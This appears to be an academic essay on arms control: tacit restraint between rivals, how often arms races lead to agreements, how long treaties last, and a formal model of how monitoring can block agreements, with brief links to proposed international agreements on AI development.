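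Small differences in counting rules can also reverse the lesson drawn from a case. The United States did not increase its number of long-range missiles from 1966 to 1979. Bunn and Holloway leave this out because the United States was fitting several warheads to each missile and, as far as they know, wanted nothing from the Soviet Union in return. Albert Carnesale and Richard Haass, whom they cite, counted it as an American initiative. Because the Soviets kept building, Carnesale and Haass took this as evidence that the Soviet Union did not respond to restraint in offensive weapons.

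The literature suggests four tests for informal restraint. Both states must have held back from something they were doing or had planned, so that their military power was lower than it would otherwise have been. Each state's restraint must have depended on the other's, as shown by public offers, private records or retaliation. Each must have been able to recognise the limit and check it at least roughly. Finally, cost, obsolescence or a full stockpile must not be enough to explain the timing and size of the restraint. This last test is the hardest to apply, and the best evidence for it is usually an unfinished programme or officials who wanted to continue it.

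Khrushchev's troop cuts are a doubtful case of informal restraint. Between 1953 and 1961 he reduced the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men. American forces shrank by about a million over much the same period, but the United States was demobilising after the Korean War and relying more on nuclear weapons, so personnel figures alone are weak evidence that the two rivals were disarming together. The Eisenhower administration dismissed the Soviet cuts as propaganda that economic conditions had forced on Moscow. Economic factors, including the need for workers on farms and in factories, probably did matter a great deal.

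Still, Khrushchev seems to have hoped for a response. He later wrote that he had wanted to show good intentions and that the West had not followed his example. In 1961, after Kennedy asked for more missiles and called up reserves over Berlin, Khrushchev abandoned the cuts he had announced the year before. Bunn and Holloway include the case among their nine reciprocal measures of 1953–92, although the United States never reciprocated. It seems better to code it as a failed attempt, alongside conference proposals that rival governments refused.

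The table applies the four tests to this case and the three earlier ones.

| Test | Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Fissile material cuts, 1964 | Nuclear initiatives, 1991–92 | Khrushchev's troop cuts, 1953–61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides held back | Yes | Partly | Yes | No: US cuts had other causes |
| Each side's restraint depended on the other's | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Soviet side only |
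| Each side could check the limit | Mostly | Barely | Partly | Partly |
| Other motives were not enough to explain it | Yes | Doubtful | Partly | No |
| Coding | Tacit restraint | Uncertain | Probable tacit restraint | Failed attempt |

The second test is more likely to identify restraint in arrangements that collapsed than in those that lasted. When one side breaks a limit and the other retaliates, a historian can see that the restraint was conditional. If both sides comply for thirty years, it may be unclear whether they were deterring each other from arming or neither wanted the weapon. A dataset coded this way will therefore make tacit restraint look more fragile than it is.

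### How much the count would change

Most of Bunn and Holloway's nine cases led to treaties or overlapped with them. For example, restraint on testing preceded the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and restraint on missile defences preceded the ABM Treaty. The main successes that a treaty count would miss are the withdrawal of missiles from Cuba and Turkey after the crisis of 1962, the moratorium on testing anti-satellite weapons from 1986 to 1997, and the 1991–92 initiatives. All of these involve Washington and Moscow, which signed many arms control treaties anyway. Adding them to the treaty lists would raise the number of agreements, which would change some rates a lot, but it would not change the share of arms races that produced at least one agreement.

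To raise that share, researchers would have to find tacit restraint in races that produced no treaty. In the invented history of eight races, where one pair signed an agreement while racing, finding tacit restraint in two others would raise the rate from 12.5 to 37.5 percent. Downs and colleagues reproduce Samuel Huntington's list of eight real arms races that did not end in war. It includes France against Germany from 1874 to 1894, and Britain against France and Russia from 1884 to 1904. Neither race ended in an arms control treaty, so both would be good places to look for tacit restraint.

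Vaynman gives a reason to expect treaty lists to miss more restraint in some relationships than in others. States that trust each other enough to limit their forces informally may write an agreement only when they become less certain of each other. The treaty's date may then mark a loss of confidence, years after the restraint began. This probably affects a rate based on all pairs of states more than one based on arms races, because states with aligned interests rarely race.

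Hostile rivals find informal restraint harder. A government considering the first move doesn't know whether its rival will respond. Bunn and Holloway, drawing on Downs and Rocke's *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), say this uncertainty seems to have deterred governments from trying, especially those that wanted quick results. A leader who moves first can also lose support at home. Soviet conservatives attacked Gorbachev for cutting troops in 1988 without getting enough in return. A leader who makes the first step conditional avoids some of this criticism, but needs a way to communicate the condition. Bunn and Holloway believe that secret talks preceded all the successful conditional measures that followed the Cuban missile crisis. Rivals who aren't speaking to each other have no treaties as a result, and probably little tacit restraint either.

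Schelling observed that tacit understandings between the superpowers concerned what they did with their weapons much more than which weapons they owned. Their bombers kept to certain lines, and neither side jammed the other's military communications. Such restraint can prevent a war while both arsenals keep growing. A count of how often rivals stop racing should exclude most of it, for the same reason it excludes hotlines.

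Some informal limits have nevertheless lasted. The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990 and the United States in 1992. Neither Russia nor the United States had resumed testing three decades later, although the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was still not in force. Bunn and Holloway count this as reciprocal restraint that Gorbachev began and the US Congress continued. A coder who dates agreements from signature would record this restraint in 1996, several years late, and one who dates them from entry into force would not record it at all.

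## Calculating how often arms races lead to agreements

Dividing Vaynman's count of about 225 agreements by Gibler and colleagues' count of 71 arms races gives 3.2 agreements per race. Using the Uppsala list of 128 agreements instead gives 1.8. Neither ratio is the share of races that led to an agreement, because many of the agreements were unrelated to any arms race.

Nobody seems to have published the share of arms races that lead to agreements. Coe and Vaynman don't give it in their article or in the part of their online appendix that documents the Cold War cases. Anyone who wants it, including people who write about agreements on AI, has to match the list of arms races with the list of agreements. The published number readers are most likely to mistake for this share is the "almost 40%" in Coe and Vaynman's abstract.

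### What the 40 percent measures

Coe and Vaynman examined Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, great-power competition between the world wars, and the Cold War rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. They calculate that these arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. This figure measures military spending, so it doesn't show how often arms races fail to produce agreements. It includes money spent by states that did reach agreements, such as the signatories of the Washington Naval Treaty, SALT I and the INF Treaty.

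Measuring arms races by spending gives a very different picture from counting them. Three races would be about 4 percent of a list of 71, but these three involved the richest countries during some of the most expensive periods in their history. That makes them worth studying to understand why the world spends so much on weapons. Their cost doesn't help much in predicting whether a particular pair of rivals will agree.

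The 40 percent may also be a loose measure of what the races cost. In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman cite the National Material Capabilities series and mention adjusting for inflation, but they do not list the countries and years they included. If they counted the whole American military budget from 1990 to 2003, they included much spending that had little to do with Iraq.

### Four rates and the questions they answer

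Arguments about whether arms control is rare tend to rely on one of four rates.

| Rate | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements per year | How much arms control do the world's governments produce? | About 0.7 a year (Vaynman) or 0.6 (Alva Myrdal Centre) |
| Share of races with a matching agreement | How often do racing states agree to limit what they are racing to build? | Not yet calculated |
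| Agreements per attempt | How often do negotiations succeed once they start? | 81% for the United States, 62% for US–Soviet talks on limits (Nelson's cases) |
| Share of military spending under limits | How much of the world's arming do agreements restrain? | Unknown; at most 29% for nuclear limits on the United States in the Cold War |

The number of agreements signed per year is the easiest rate to calculate, but it has the least to do with arms races. It tends to rise with the number of governments. The Correlates of War Project counts 23 states in 1816 and 195 two centuries later, so the number of pairs of states grew from 253 to 18,915. If the number of agreements per year had grown tenfold over the same period, the rate per pair would still have fallen by 87 percent.

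The share of spending under limits is the hardest to calculate, because governments don't divide their budgets by what treaties cover. For the United States, the cost of nuclear weapons gives an upper bound on the share that nuclear treaties limited. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman cite Stephen Schwartz's estimate that the American nuclear weapons programme cost at least $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars. Schwartz put the rest of American defence spending from 1940 to 1996 at about $13.2 trillion, so nuclear weapons took about 29 percent of the total. The share under treaty limits was surely much smaller, because no treaty capped the number of American missiles before 1972, and SALT I limited silos and submarines, not the missiles and warheads that went into them.

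A limit on one weapon can also lead states to spend more on another. The interwar naval treaties held down spending on large warships for more than a decade while other arming continued. To estimate the net savings, a researcher would have to subtract whatever navies then spent on extra cruisers from the savings on battleships.

### Matching agreements to races

The remaining rate in the table, the share of races with a matching agreement, comes closest to what most people want to know. Calculating it requires a rule for matching agreements to races. One reasonable rule counts an agreement if both racing states are parties to it, it limits the forces they were racing to build, and both signed it during the race or within five years of its end. The five years are arbitrary, but some allowance seems necessary because, as Koubi found, states tend to agree when a buildup is already slowing. The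 peacesciencer version of the list doesn't name the weapons, so the coder will need to identify them from historical sources.

The table below applies the rule to four entries from the list of 71.

| Race | Nearest agreement | Limits the same forces? | Within five years? | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and an Allied power, before 1914 | Treaty of Versailles, 1919 | Yes | Barely | Only if imposed terms count |
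| China and Japan, 1940–44 | Japan's surrender and disarmament, 1945 | Yes | Yes | Only if imposed terms count |
| Spain and Morocco, early 1970s | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No | Yes | No |
| Somalia and Ethiopia, 1970s | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No | Yes | No |

All four states in the last two rows signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but nobody suggests that they were racing to build biological weapons. Without the condition about forces, both races would count as successes. Somalia and Ethiopia also agreed in 1988 to pull their troops back from their border, which a coder might count if they accepted demilitarised strips and allowed fifteen years instead of five.

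Imposed terms have a larger effect on the rate. Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles about five weeks short of five years after the war began. Because the list splits the race between the two alliances into pairs, this one treaty could count as a success for several races under a five-year limit, but it would match none of them under a four-year limit.

None of the four races led to a negotiated limit on the forces involved, but this is weak evidence about the other 67. Miller has since dropped two of the four from the list. A proper test would use every race or a random sample. A race between any two of the United States, Britain and Japan around the time of the Washington Naval Treaty would satisfy the rule, because all three were building battleships when they negotiated it. But a list based on total budgets could easily miss that race, and so leave out one of the best-known successes,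 because military spending was falling after the First World War.

Suppose, as an invented result, that someone checked all 71 races and found five matches. The rate would be 7 percent. With so few matches it needs a margin of error, and a common choice for small counts is the Wilson interval. For *x* matches in *n* races, its ends are

(*x* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4)) / (*n* + *z*²),

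where *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. Five matches in 71 races give a range of about 3 to 15 percent. The simpler textbook formula gives 1 to 13 percent, and it fails completely if there are no matches, because it then reports a rate of zero with no uncertainty at all. The Wilson interval for no matches runs from zero to 5 percent.

Even 3 to 15 percent is too narrow. The formula treats the races as independent, which the pairs from the First World War were not. If the 71 races contained only as much information as 40 independent ones, the range around 7 percent would be about 2 to 19 percent. The interval also ignores coding mistakes. If a second coder accepted three doubtful cases that the first had rejected, the rate would rise from 7 to 11 percent.

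The success rate per attempt is no more precise. Eight of the 13 US–Soviet negotiations on limits succeeded, or 62 percent, with a Wilson interval of 36 to 82 percent. A forecaster who multiplied a rate of attempts by a rate of success would have to account for the uncertainty in both.

### Agreements compared with wars

Vaynman describes arms control as "just somewhat more frequent than interstate war". The Correlates of War Project lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, or about five a decade. Vaynman's list has about seven agreements a decade and the Uppsala list about six. These rates support the comparison, but it probably understates how common agreements have been since 1816, because very few of them date from the eighteenth century. If all 225 came after 1815, the rate would be almost eleven a decade, a little more than twice that of wars.

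Still, the two counts have very different thresholds. The Correlates of War Project counts a war only if it killed at least 1,000 people in battle, while Vaynman counts agreements however minor. The project also lists more than 2,000 military disputes, most of them minor, which might be a fairer comparison for minor agreements. The counts also aren't independent. Vaynman includes treaties that end wars, so a century with more wars will tend to have more agreements.

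The 71 races average four a decade, fewer than either wars or agreements, so it doesn't make sense to call agreements "rare" because there are few of them in the world. "Rare" could mean that few races lead to an agreement, which nobody has measured, or that agreements restrain little of the world's spending on weapons, which is almost certainly true. The second meaning is enough for Coe and Vaynman's puzzle, which is why states waste so much money on arming.

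### The rise in agreements, and the losses since

Agreements have become more frequent. Coe and Vaynman date most of them to the second half of the twentieth century and suggest that satellites and intercepted communications made rivals easier to watch. The growing number of states must also have contributed, and so must nuclear weapons, which gave the superpowers something new to negotiate about.

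In *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, Lippert (2025) counts 37 European agreements on conventional forces since 1919, treating each defeated country's peace terms as a separate agreement. Lippert also judges whether governments in each period were optimistic about peace.

| Period | Outlook | Agreements | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919–1932 | Optimistic | 14 | 1.0 |
| 1933–1939 | Negative | 3 | 0.4 |
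| 1944–1948 | Optimistic | 7 | 1.4 |
| 1948–1986 | Negative | 3 | 0.1 |
| 1987–1991 | Optimistic | 3 | 0.6 |
| 1991–2001 | Optimistic | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2001–2014 | Negative | 1 | 0.1 |
| Since 2014 | Negative | 1 | 0.1 |

Governments made 29 agreements in about 34 years of optimistic periods and eight in about 69 years of negative ones, so they agreed roughly seven times as often when they expected peace. Peace terms after the Second World War explain only a little of this difference. Without the years 1944–1948, the optimistic rate would still be more than six times the negative one. Hindsight may explain more, since it is hard to call a period pessimistic if governments signed many treaties during it. If the pattern is real, it counts against the idea that a dangerous arms race will push rivals to negotiate. The Cold War arms race was the most expensive in history, yet there were only three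 agreements on conventional forces in Europe during its first four decades.

Specialists often look back on the decade from 1988 to 1998 as a "golden era" of arms control, according to a 2021 review by Eric Edelman, a former American official, for the Washington think tank CSBA. The United States has since left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over members' territory, in 2020. Russia suspended its part in the CFE Treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. New agreements have also become less frequent. Budlong (2021), in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, identifies two nuclear agreements of this century as the most notable: the 2015 Iran deal, which the United States left three years later, and the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

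The end of the INF Treaty shows how an agreement between two rivals can fail when a third state starts to arm. The treaty barred the United States and Russia from having land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, while China, Pakistan and others were free to build them. By 2005 Russia's defence minister was complaining to Washington about this. In 2007 the two governments invited other countries to join the treaty, but none did. Russia then developed a missile that broke the limits. By 2020 China had more than 1,250 land-based missiles in that range, according to the Pentagon. A count of US–Russian agreements would record a success in 1987 and a loss in 2019, although by then the race also involved China, which had never signed the treaty.

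New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed only one extension, which Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. Any restraint since then has been tacit, so a list of treaties in force won't include it.

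### How long agreements last

A count of signatures can hide losses like these, because the number of agreements in force also depends on how long they last. In the long run, the number in force equals the number signed per year multiplied by their average life. If governments sign one agreement every two years and agreements last twenty years on average, ten will be in force. If the average life falls to ten years, the number in force will eventually fall to five, even if governments keep signing at the same rate.

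Lippert gives the current status of 29 European agreements in a shorter list that combines the peace terms after each world war. Ten of them, about a third, are in force. Eight of the ten restrict forces only in particular places, such as the Åland Islands or the buffer zone in Cyprus. The other two are the 1990 settlement that capped Germany's forces and a 1996 agreement among the states of the former Yugoslavia, which is the only one that still sets national limits for several recent enemies.

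An agreement can end without having failed. The Western European Union's controls on armaments, agreed in 1954 and aimed mainly at West Germany, ended because nobody needed them any more. To allow for such cases, Lippert scored 22 agreements from 0 for failure to 1 for success, based on how long they lasted and whether and why their members went to war. The eight agreements that capped national forces while great powers were rivals did worst, with an average score of 0.48, compared with 0.86 for the seven that involved great-power rivals but set no national caps. The two of the eight that scored 1 are the settlements that followed the Second World War and the 1990 settlement for Germany, and neither was a bargain between equals.

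Lippert concluded that agreements are more likely to fail when they combine great-power rivalry with national limits, or when great-power rivals have no outside body to carry out the terms. The evidence on national limits is stronger. Agreements on Svalbard, Åland and the Turkish Straits all scored 1 without a powerful outside body, which suggests that rivals can keep an agreement without one if they only have to stay out of a place. Some of the scores look generous. The 2008 peace plan for Georgia also scored 1, although Russia never pulled its forces back to their pre-war positions as the plan required.

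Budlong similarly found that nuclear agreements without a verification regime tended to last longer, and suggests that there may be an ideal level of verification. A simpler explanation is that agreements that require little of their members need little checking and give them little reason to leave. Budlong measured only whether an agreement remained in force, so a treaty that its members quietly violated could still count as lasting.

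In 2013 Nelson argued almost the opposite, that broad agreements with extensive inspections and information exchanges last longer than modest ones. Nelson's main example was the CFE Treaty, and he credited its durability to its intrusive confidence-building measures. Russia had already suspended its participation by then, and it withdrew in 2023.

### Whether agreements reduced arming

A treaty can stay in force without reducing anyone's weapons. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, but it counted a bomber as one warhead however many it carried. Edelman notes in the CSBA paper that both sides could therefore add warheads under the treaty, and that Russia did. In his view, arms control did little to stabilise the US–Soviet race and often helped each side justify programmes it wanted anyway. The deep cuts came only after the dispute over Europe had faded. Edelman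 is a sceptic who defended leaving the INF Treaty, but the timing of the cuts supports his view and fits Lippert's finding that agreements cluster in optimistic periods.

*Arms control agreements*, the Rochester thesis on treaties from 1816 to 1987, has the broadest statistical evidence. Military spending stayed restrained for about three years after a treaty, and then states resumed building up, whether the treaty limited arms or set humanitarian rules for war. The treaties may not have caused the restraint, because a humanitarian rule such as a ban on exploding bullets gives a government no reason to cut its military budget. Governments may sign both kinds of treaty in calmer years.

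If the treaties did cause it, three years could still save a lot of money. Suppose that spending would have grown by 8 percent a year and that a treaty holds it flat for three years. If growth then resumes at the old rate, spending in every later year will be about 21 percent lower than it would have been. But if the two states spend faster to catch up, the saving may disappear within a few years. To tell these outcomes apart, a researcher would have to follow the budgets for a decade or more after each treaty, and by then new governments, new rivals or a war may also have changed them.

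## Why monitoring can prevent an agreement

Inspectors may see too much, a danger Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off. They built a formal model of two rival states to work out when this danger prevents an agreement, even if the inspectors are competent and cheap.

### The two states and their choices

State A wants state B not to arm. In each period they have something worth 1 to divide, such as the revenue of a disputed province. A can take a costly action against B, which ends the game, or offer B a share for that period. B then decides whether to admit monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B rejects the offer, the game also ends in conflict.

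If B accepts, B can spend resources on trying to arm, and A doesn't see this choice directly. If the attempt succeeds, A learns of it at once and has to offer B more from then on. If it fails, A may or may not learn of it at the start of the next period, and B can try again.

Conflict in the model can mean that A invades B, launches limited strikes, imposes sanctions, supports a coup or builds up its own military. Coe and Vaynman treat these actions as equivalent because each is a costly way for A to preserve its power relative to B's.

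The table gives the model's symbols, in slightly simplified notation, with values for an invented example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a payoff of 1 next period is worth now | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one attempt to arm succeeds | 0.1 |
| *k* | Cost to B of one attempt | 0.1 |
| *u* | Chance that A detects a failed attempt by unilateral monitoring | 0.3 |
| *t* | The same chance if B admits monitoring | At least 0.3 |
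| *W*ᴬ, *W*ᴮ | What conflict is worth to A and to B if B is unarmed and closed to monitoring | 5.5 and 4 |
| *W*ᴬ(*t*), *W*ᴮ(*t*) | The same if B is open to monitoring at level *t* | Depends on *t* |
| *N* | What conflict is worth to B once it has armed | 8 |
| *V*ᴬ, *V*ᴮ | What A and B can expect if they make no deal | 5.5 and 4 |

Payoffs are discounted totals over all future periods. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, an income of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10. Conflict leaves the two states with 9.5 between them, so it destroys 0.5.

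Without a deal, B will try to arm, because an attempt costs 0.1 and brings an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.1 × (8 − 4), or 0.36. If A tolerated this, B's repeated attempts would cost about 0.53 in all, leaving 9.47 to divide. B would not accept less than 4, so A would get 5.47. A would get 5.5 from conflict, so it attacks or counter-arms instead.

B also stays closed to monitoring when there is no deal. According to Coe and Vaynman, it does so only to protect its position in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which A already expects. A state's refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence of what it is building.

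### Deals that rely on spies and satellites

In a deal, A gives B a larger share for as long as it doesn't catch B arming. If it does catch B, both go back to behaving as they would have without a deal. The most that A can add to B's share is the surplus *S*, the value that the deal saves:

*S* = 1/(1 − δ) − *V*ᴬ − *V*ᴮ

In the example *S* is 0.5. Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 2 says that a closed deal, which relies on unilateral monitoring alone, is possible if and only if

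δ[λ + *u*(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*N* − *V*ᴮ) − *k*.

The right-hand side is B's temptation, meaning the expected gain from an attempt minus its cost. The left-hand side is the reward B puts at risk. B loses this reward if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then knows about it, or if the attempt fails and A detects it.

With the example's numbers, the condition becomes 0.45 × (0.1 + 0.9*u*) ≥ 0.26, so A needs to detect at least 53 percent of failed attempts. Its spies and satellites detect only 30 percent, so a closed deal is impossible.

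Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. They conclude in Corollary 1 that a closed deal is possible if A's spies and satellites meet this requirement, and impossible otherwise. The stronger B's temptation to cheat, the more A must be able to detect. The requirement depends on both the weapon and the limit. A deal that allows a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a state gains much less from hiding a 101st weapon than from hiding its first.

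### Deals that let monitors in

Under an open deal, B admits inspectors, permits overflights or reports what it owns, and its chance of being caught if it cheats rises from *u* to *t*. But A's prospects in a conflict may also improve. Inspectors can recruit sources or identify targets, and A may infer from B's reports what B left out.

This gives both sides a new way to break the deal. A can use what it has learned and attack while B is still open. B can expel the monitors first and then arm, which tells A immediately that the deal is over but denies it the advantage of striking while B is exposed. Proposition 3 therefore has two conditions, and an open deal is possible if and only if it meets both:

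δ[λ + *t*(1 − λ)]*S*′ ≥ δλ(*N* − *P*ᴮ) − *k*

1 + δ*W*ᴬ(*t*) − *k* + δ[λ*N* + (1 − λ)*V*ᴮ] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here *P*ᴬ and *P*ᴮ are what the two states get if A catches B cheating while B is open, and *S*′ is 1/(1 − δ) − *P*ᴬ − *P*ᴮ. If *W*ᴬ(*t*) is larger than *V*ᴬ, A prefers to start a conflict at once, so *P*ᴬ is *W*ᴬ(*t*) and *P*ᴮ is *W*ᴮ(*t*). Otherwise *P*ᴬ is *V*ᴬ and *P*ᴮ is *V*ᴮ.

The first condition is the transparency requirement again. The second, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement, is that the total must be large enough to give A at least what it could get by exploiting B's openness, and B at least what it could get by expelling the monitors and arming.

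Suppose monitoring at level *t* moves *s* × (*t* − 0.3) of conflict value from B to A, so *s* measures how much the monitoring harms B. If *s* is 0.3 and *t* is 0.6, A could get 5.59 from conflict. A will therefore leave B at most 4.41, which is worth 3.97 to B one period earlier. The table compares this value with what B would get by cheating, for several levels of harm and detection.

| Harm (*s*) | Detection (*t*) | B complies | B arms in secret | B expels the monitors and arms | Deal? |
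|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 4.05 | 4.02 | 3.86 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.97 | 3.95 | 3.86 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.89 | 3.75 | 3.86 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.87 | 3.90 | 3.86 | No |
| 1 | 0.7 | 3.69 | 3.66 | 3.86 | No |

When *s* is 0.3, any detection chance from about 0.55 to 1 supports a deal. Once *s* exceeds about 0.76, no detection chance does. When *s* is 1, for example, B complies only if the chance is at least 0.60, but the security requirement allows no more than 0.51. With *t* at 0.7, A would have to give B about 4.29 to keep the monitors in, which would leave A with 5.71, less than the 5.9 it could get by attacking.

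These numbers illustrate Corollary 3, which states that when unilateral monitoring isn't good enough, rivals can make a deal if and only if the transparency–security trade-off is not too severe. Here, a deal is possible only if monitoring reduces B's value for conflict by at most 0.21, or about 5 percent. The deal saves only 0.5, which has to offset both A's temptation to exploit the monitoring and B's temptation to arm.

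A deal would be easier to reach if conflict were more destructive. If A expected 5 from conflict instead of 5.5, and nothing else changed, any detection chance from about 0.50 to 1 would support a deal even when *s* is 1. A would still learn B's secrets but would have less reason to use them. States that could destroy each other should therefore be able to tolerate more inspection than states that could fight and recover, unless inspectors might discover how to win with few losses.

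### Why fear of cheating is not enough

If *s* is zero, a detection chance of 0.53 is enough for an open deal, and B can provide it at no risk. Coe and Vaynman's Corollary 2 shows more generally that when monitoring does not affect how a conflict would go, some level of monitoring short of perfect always supports a deal.

In the example, perfect monitoring would deter B even if arming gave it almost the whole 10. This is surprising, because one would expect a large enough prize to make any promise worthless. But with perfect monitoring, A would be no worse off under a deal than without one. If B cheats, A sees it at once and responds just as it would have without a deal. If B doesn't cheat, both save the cost of arming and of the response.

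Debs and Monteiro had shown that arming leads to war only if a state can conceal its decision to arm. Coe and Vaynman ask why B would want to keep its ability to conceal arming when it could gain from giving it up. They argue that B keeps it because A can't credibly promise not to exploit what the monitors see.

The result depends more on how quickly B can arm than on the size of the prize. If an attempt to arm succeeded 20 percent of the time instead of 10, complying would be worth 4.05 to B and arming 4.22, even if A were certain to detect every failed attempt. Above a success rate of about 15 percent, no amount of harmless monitoring is enough to keep B from arming. This is because A would attack immediately without a deal, but under a deal it waits until it sees an attempt. B therefore gets one attempt before A responds, which may be enough if its programme is very fast.

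Coe and Vaynman rule this out by assuming that periods are short, so B can't achieve much before A reacts. That assumption is reasonable for battleships, which took years to build, but less reasonable for a weapon that a state could finish within weeks of expelling the inspectors. With such a weapon, fear of cheating could prevent a deal by itself, so the model's most striking result seems to hold only when the monitoring state has time to respond.

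### What makes monitoring harmful

Inspectors have to search more places, more often, if a weapon is small, quick to make or similar to something civilian. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into bombs. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, so inspectors could watch them without going near many secrets. Work on the bomb itself can take place at almost any military base and look like ordinary tests of explosives.

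How much inspectors learn by accident depends on the country they inspect. An inspection reveals little new if private firms own the relevant factories and newspapers already report on military affairs. But even a short visit may be dangerous for a country if its army owns the factories and the same buildings house other weapons or the leader's bodyguards. The same treaty can therefore be safe for one side but not the other.

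Governments could sometimes avoid inspections by agreeing to a limit that is wider than necessary, because it may be easier to check. In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman suggest that the great powers between the world wars could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that spies would not have had to tell a tractor factory from a tank factory. Nobody wanted to give up tractors, though, and rivals considering a wider limit have to weigh its economic cost against the military disadvantage of inspections. The model leaves this choice out.

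### Testing the other assumptions

Only B can arm in the main model. In Coe and Vaynman's online appendix, both states can arm and monitor each other. The main results still hold, but the saving from the deal now has to outweigh both states' temptation to cheat. If A's temptation were as strong as B's and the deal still saved only 0.5, even perfect monitoring would not be enough. The saving would have to double for the threshold to return to 0.53, which is plausible when both states are spending heavily, since each would save its own costs. A deal also fails if the trade-off is too severe for either state, so one very secretive government can prevent an agreement that its rival would find safe.

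Inspections are free in the model. Coe and Vaynman say that the budgetary cost of inspections is usually negligible compared with that of arming or war. Vaynman is more cautious in a later book, and says that frequent inspections, extra satellites and permanent equipment cost considerably more than self-reporting. Inspections can also be disruptive. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, quotes the chief American negotiator of New START, who had heard "loud and clear" from the military about the cost of eliminating weapons and the interruptions that inspections caused.

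An older body of theory assumes the opposite, that inspections are scarce. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes a game in which an inspector must spread a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods, while the other side counts the visits and chooses when to cheat. If A could detect cheating only through a visit, and could make three random visits in every ten periods, it would catch 30 percent of B's attempts. It would need six visits to catch more than 53 percent. B could also wait until A had used up its visits, so A has to keep some in reserve.

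Monitoring can prevent an agreement simply by costing too much. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development by two countries that both pay for monitoring. With the paper's illustrative values, each country gains 1.5 from the pause, and enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each 0.86 at the start. If monitoring cost twice as much, it would cost each country more than it gains from the pause, and neither would join.

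The cost of deterrence in Gan's model also rises over time, because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause and could break out of it faster. After two years, the time available to respond has fallen from 12 months to under six, and the monitoring needed costs 1.8, more than the pause is worth. Gan leaves out the harm that transparency can do to a country's security, so the two models describe separate obstacles, and a real agreement could face both.

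### False alarms and uncertain rivals

In the model, monitoring misses some cheating but never produces a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results qualitatively, but that seems too optimistic for numbers like those in the example. Suppose that monitoring is harmless, that each period in which B complies carries a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and that any alarm ends the deal for good. The deal is then worth less to both sides because it will probably collapse eventually, so B has less to lose by cheating. A needs a detection chance of about 0.88, up from 0.53. No deal is possible if the false alarm rate is above about 7 percent. Rivals could reduce the damage by investigating an alarm before they retaliate, but that usually requires another inspection.

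The two states also know each other's payoffs, including how much harm monitoring would do. If A doesn't know that its inspectors threaten B's security, it may take B's refusal to admit them as proof that B is arming. Coe and Vaynman believe the United States made this mistake with Iraq.

Uncertainty can also make deals more likely, which is the main argument of Vaynman's book. It can lead friendly governments to put informal limits in writing and enemies to sign agreements they would otherwise have rejected. Political upheaval in a rival state gives former sceptics a reason to try an agreement, because the rival might now comply, but they insist on intrusive monitoring in case it doesn't. This could explain why two states reject a deal one year and accept it the next, even with the same weapons and inspectors, which the 2019 model does not explain.

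### Who decides how much monitoring is enough

Each state in the model is a single decision-maker, so the level of monitoring that A needs follows from its payoffs. Real governments argue about how much monitoring they need. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government would accept, not seismologists' calculations.

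If *s* is 0.4 in the example, detection chances from 0.55 to 0.83 support a deal. But if A's legislature refuses to ratify a treaty with a detection chance below 0.9, no treaty is possible, even though both leaders would have accepted one. Coe and Vaynman argue that such disputes are hard to settle only because of the trade-off, since B could otherwise satisfy A's hawks by opening up further. Harmless inspections would indeed solve the problem in this case, but so would a less demanding legislature, so it seems arbitrary to blame only the trade-off.

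The threat of punishment also has to be believable, so Coe and Vaynman require that A would want to carry it out. But once A has caught B, a new deal would still save 0.5, so A may be tempted to forgive. If B expects this, the threat deters it less.

In Gan's model, the threat to restart a paused programme can fail completely. In one version, a race to build advanced AI carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, so the leading country would rather keep waiting than restart its own programme, even after catching the other country cheating. No amount of monitoring deters a rival that knows this. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of joint safety research have made a race less dangerous.

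### Trusted third parties

If the problem is the information inspectors gather, the two states could give the job to someone who won't share that information. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superhuman AI, an ideal process would reveal only whether a state is complying. A neutral inspectorate could in principle come close by going wherever it needed to and telling A only whether the other state is complying. In the model, this sets *s* to zero, and Corollary 2 then guarantees a deal.

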